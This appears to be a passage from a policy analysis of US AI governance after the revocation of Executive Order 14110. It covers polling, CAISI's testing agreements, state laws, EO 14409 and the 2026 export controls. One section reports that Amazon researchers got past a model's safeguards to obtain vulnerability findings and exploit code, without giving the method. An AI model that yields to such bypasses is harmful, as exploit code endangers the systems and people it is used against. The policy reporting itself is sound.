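Adam Thierer argued in R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that Biden was partly to blame for the lack of a statute, because the order had "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing support in both parties for legislation. If the order had been the main obstacle, its removal should have helped. Yet nearly eleven months after the revocation, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, a Democrat who co-chairs the bipartisan AI caucus, still complained in his office's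 *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump’s AI Order* (2025) that Congress had been "slow to respond" and that there was no strong federal policy. Thierer could answer that the damage had already been done, which nobody can test. Still, Congress had been slow to regulate technology long before Biden's order.

Democrats in Congress also became more critical of executive orders once Trump was using them. In December 2025 Representative Ted Lieu of California attacked Trump's order against state AI laws, saying "an executive order cannot create law" (*REP LIEU Statement on Trump’s Executive Order Restricting State Regulation of AI*, 2025). Lieu was defending the states, and Biden had at least cited a statute for the reporting rule. But Republicans had made a similar argument against Biden, and both arguments imply that Congress should have written the rules.

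### What the public thought

Very few polls have asked about this order. Shortly after Biden signed it, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, surveyed 1,132 registered voters through online panels. Its *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations* reports that 69% supported the order and 15% opposed it, with 64% of Republicans in favour. The sponsor had an interest in that result, but the commercial pollster Ipsos found similar support in November 2023 when it asked Americans about the order's main ideas. In Ipsos' *There’s strong bipartisan support for Biden’s executive order on AI*, more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported standards for testing whether AI is safe. A similar share supported guidance to prevent discrimination in housing and other federal programmes, in contrast to how the Republican platform later described the order.

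There is hardly any polling on repeal itself. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute polled nearly 1,000 people online and gave the results to Politico. Robertson (2024), in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, reported that 43% of Republicans favoured repealing the order, about 20 points more than among Democrats. So even in Trump's own party, fewer than half of respondents backed his promise to repeal it. The rest did not necessarily want to keep the order, because many respondents were unsure about AI policy. When asked how strict Trump should be, 29% of all respondents chose "not sure", as many as wanted the strictest rules.

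Answers in the same poll depended heavily on how the question was worded. Respondents chose keeping Americans safe from AI over staying ahead of China by a 15-point margin. But when asked to choose between secure models that would protect against China and less secure ones that might protect free speech, they favoured keeping advanced AI from China by 43 points.

Between 27 January and 5 February 2025, after the revocation, the Marquette Law School Poll (2025) measured opinion on Trump's early actions. Its main table covers eight policies, including pardons for the January 6 defendants and renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but none of them concerns AI.

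Polls on AI rules in general are far more common, and by 2026 they pointed strongly one way:

- The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning think tank, and YouGov polled 1,000 Americans in May. Mitchell (2026), in *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order*, reported that 82% wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety and 4% were opposed.
- Rasmussen Reports, which pays for its own polls, asked 1,074 likely voters in mid-September whether the government needs to regulate AI or should leave it to the free market. In Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, 64% chose regulation and 26% the market.
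- The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. According to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.
- Quinnipiac University asked adults whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 86% in support and 9% opposed.

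A separate national poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), found that 71% of registered voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. The university released it on 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections.

None of these questions mentions Biden's order, and "guardrails" could mean anything from a licensing system to protection for children. The question about White House vetting comes closest to the reporting rule, but vetting is more demanding. Republicans may also have found vetting easier to support because Trump was President. The results make it hard to argue that the public wanted the government to stay out of AI, but they don't show how many people would have kept this order.

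They are also weak evidence of how much people cared. A poll of 1,502 registered voters in September 2026 found that AI came last on a list of 13 issues. Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned the poll for his new organisation (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*), so he had good reason to hope AI would rank higher. Trump had openly promised in his platform to revoke Executive Order 14110 and won the election, which gave him a fair claim to a mandate. But if AI still ranked last in 2026, very few people can have voted for him in 2024 because of that promise.

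## What survived and what the government later rebuilt

The revocation completely ended only one of the main protections that agencies had built under the Biden order, the developers' reports. The Trump administration kept most of the others in some form. In 2026 it began to influence when companies released their most capable models, which went well beyond anything in Biden's order.

| Biden-era measure | What the Trump administration did | Result |
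|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports to Commerce | Ended them on 20 January 2025 without a compulsory replacement | Dropped |
| AI Safety Institute (AISI) | Renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and turned it towards national security | Changed |
| Memo on agencies' use of AI (M-24-10) | Replaced it in April 2025, keeping testing and appeals but not several civil rights duties | Changed |
| Memo on buying AI (M-24-18) | Replaced it in April 2025 and added a preference for American products | Changed |
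| DNA synthesis screening | Ordered a new framework in May 2025 | Changed |
| Model evaluation and standards | Gave CAISI much of this work in the July 2025 AI Action Plan | Kept |

### Federal agencies and DNA suppliers

A 2020 statute required the budget office to guide agencies on AI, so revoking the Biden order could not leave them without guidance for long. In April 2025 the office replaced its memo M-24-10 with M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" uses of AI. Agencies must still test these systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them, keep humans in charge and offer a way to appeal. They no longer have to look specifically for discrimination and reduce it, or tell people when a system has contributed to a decision against them. If a federal agency ran software like the program that cut Tammy Dobbs's care in Arkansas, she could still appeal, but she might never learn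 that software was involved.

The memo on buying AI changed less. Its replacement, M-25-22, still tells agencies to avoid depending on one supplier and to stop vendors from training commercial models on government data without permission.

Synthetic DNA screening fared worse, at least at first. In May 2025, just as federally funded researchers were due to start buying only from suppliers that screen their orders, Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. The office missed that deadline. Meanwhile, the AI Action Plan called for compulsory screening with real enforcement, a stricter policy than Biden's. The administration plainly agreed with the aim, but it interrupted a working policy before it had a replacement ready.

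### The testing institute

Revoking the Biden order did not close the AI Safety Institute, because the order did not mention it. The Commerce Department had set up the institute within NIST in 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it a mandate more focused on security risks and foreign models, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The AI Action Plan then assigned CAISI much of the government's work on testing models, though only as recommendations.

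CAISI has very little money for all this. The Institute for Progress puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million and estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the plan assigns to it. Britain's equivalent has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, a news site that covers AI.

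CAISI's access to models has grown, however. Biden's institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI renegotiated those and, on 5 May 2026, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often handed over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do.

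In one respect this is better than the reporting rule, which would have had officials read a company's account of its own tests. But the agreements are voluntary, and for more than 15 months after the revocation, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had no federal duty to report and no announced agreement with CAISI.

No statute sets out CAISI's duties, which makes it easy to overrule. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre's web page, lists an assessment of a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the ban was either partial or short. A bill before the House Science Committee (2026) would write CAISI's duties into law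 but keep the testing agreements voluntary.

### California and New York

The federal rule's 10^26 threshold survives in state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any computation they later use to modify it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold.

Under SB 53, covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months.

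Developers therefore got little lasting relief from the threshold that investors had attacked. In some ways SB 53 demands more than Biden's order did, since the public can read much of what companies produce under it. But a state emergency office is a poor substitute for the Commerce Department when the danger is a nationwide cyberattack on banks, and SB 53 does not require notice of planned training runs. Trump's December 2025 order is aimed at overriding state AI laws, although only Congress or a court can cancel one.

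### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was limiting the release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The news alarmed officials and pushed the White House towards safety measures it had resisted, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

The Institute for Progress believes the government was largely unprepared. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in bank heads. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids, hospitals and other essential services, still had no access to Mythos. CISA had also lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

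Trump nearly signed an order in May but called it off because he thought it could harm American competitiveness. That draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model. David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post but still advised the President, secured a 30-day window instead and kept the review voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

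Trump signed the narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order's text, gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
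3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order also set up a clearinghouse where officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

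The order sets no date for public release, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out. A developer and the government could agree to limit a model to trusted partners indefinitely. Many reports nevertheless described the 30 days as a wait before public release.

### Export controls and the limited launch of GPT-5.6

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. It limited Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations for defensive work and put Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, on general sale. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both.

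The controls barred access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited a vulnerability.

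Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. This suggests that the Amazon researchers' method had not unlocked anything especially dangerous. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also built a new filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

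On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable became publicly available again the next day. CAISI had studied the models, but Transformer reports that CAISI's findings had little influence on the outcome, which depended more on cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for the limited release. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

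### The August framework and the September accord

The voluntary framework that EO 14409 called for was ready by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The White House declined to publish it, so only potential participants would know the details, according to Forlini (2026) in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether participating companies could still share models with foreign governments.

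On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court, though it mentions future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

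That day Trump also ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. Trump had recently put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy. The centre's technical work continued. On 24 November it sought public comment on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

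### If the Biden order had stood

If Trump had left the Biden order alone, Commerce had finalised its quarterly reporting regulation, and Congress had renewed the part of the Defense Production Act that authorised it, Anthropic would almost certainly have had to report on Mythos. Anthropic does not usually publish how much computation it uses, but by 2026 a leading developer's most capable model would very likely exceed the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

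Commerce would have learned about the training run first. The proposed regulation covered runs that a company planned to start within six months. If Anthropic began training in October 2025, it would have had to report the plan by about July 2025, nine months before it announced Mythos. Commerce could then have asked how Anthropic would protect the weights from theft, though neither would have known yet how well the model could hack.

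The test results would have come much later. The order specifically covered red-teaming on software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had clearly done, so it would have had to report its findings. But if it ran those tests in February and March 2026, they would have fallen into the April round of reports. Anthropic would then have had 30 days to answer Commerce's questions, so it could have met every deadline and still delivered the details in May, after its public announcement. Officials who had known about the run since July could have asked for results sooner, and I think a competent office would have, but the schedule did not guarantee that they would get them before the announcement.

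With a few weeks' warning, the government could have called in the banks and arranged access for CISA earlier. The reports would have gone to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which imposed the export controls in June 2026. The reporting rule did not let officials block a release, but the bureau's power over exports came from a different law, not from the Biden order or EO 14409. The bureau could have tried to use that power to restrict the model or block its release.

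Mythos is a fairly weak example of what the country lost, though. Anthropic limited the release voluntarily, announced the danger publicly, and says it had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. The reporting rule would have mattered more with a developer that wanted to keep quiet. It also wouldn't have revealed the problem that led to the June controls, because Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable's safeguards and Anthropic would have had to report only its own tests. The slow response in April also had causes that no report could fix, such as the cuts at CISA.

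### Licensing or cooperation

The Center for American Progress, which had condemned the revocation, argues that Trump has created a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". It says the Biden order's two main kinds of regulation, on AI developers and on cloud companies, were small by comparison. It concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can now decide in secret who gets a powerful model and when, without a clear statute, published standards or a set route to court. It warns that a president could, for instance, favour a company in which his family had invested, though it does not claim that this has happened.

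Critics on the right agree with much of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the June order really set up involuntary licensing, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller AI companies were also unhappy about the secrecy.

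The administration says it works "hand-in-hand with American industry", in contrast to Biden's top-down approach, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. EO 14409 as written fits that description, because it covers a few models and one kind of danger, and companies can decline to take part. The export controls don't fit it, because they gave Anthropic no choice. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing those controls imposed on Anthropic, so its consent is weak evidence of cooperation.

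For the companies, losing a flagship product for 18 days is surely a heavier burden than the roughly 333 hours of paperwork a year that Commerce estimated for the reporting rule. The rule was also more open than the tests under EO 14409, which are classified. Individual answers were confidential, but anyone could read the threshold and the questions and comment on the draft.

Still, the new system has one technical advantage. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls the new system's benchmark a "sturdier foundation for model review" than the Biden order, because it measures when a model has become dangerous. A hacking test could catch a capable model that a compute threshold would have missed because it took little computation to train, as DeepSeek's R1 did.

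That comparison is slightly unfair to Biden, whose order used computation as a stopgap to get notice before training. No capability test can give that notice. EO 14409 tests only for hacking, while Biden's rule also covered biological weapons and self-replication. The NYU centre's main complaint is that the administration built a good test but refused to make it compulsory, so a developer whose model might fail can choose not to submit it.
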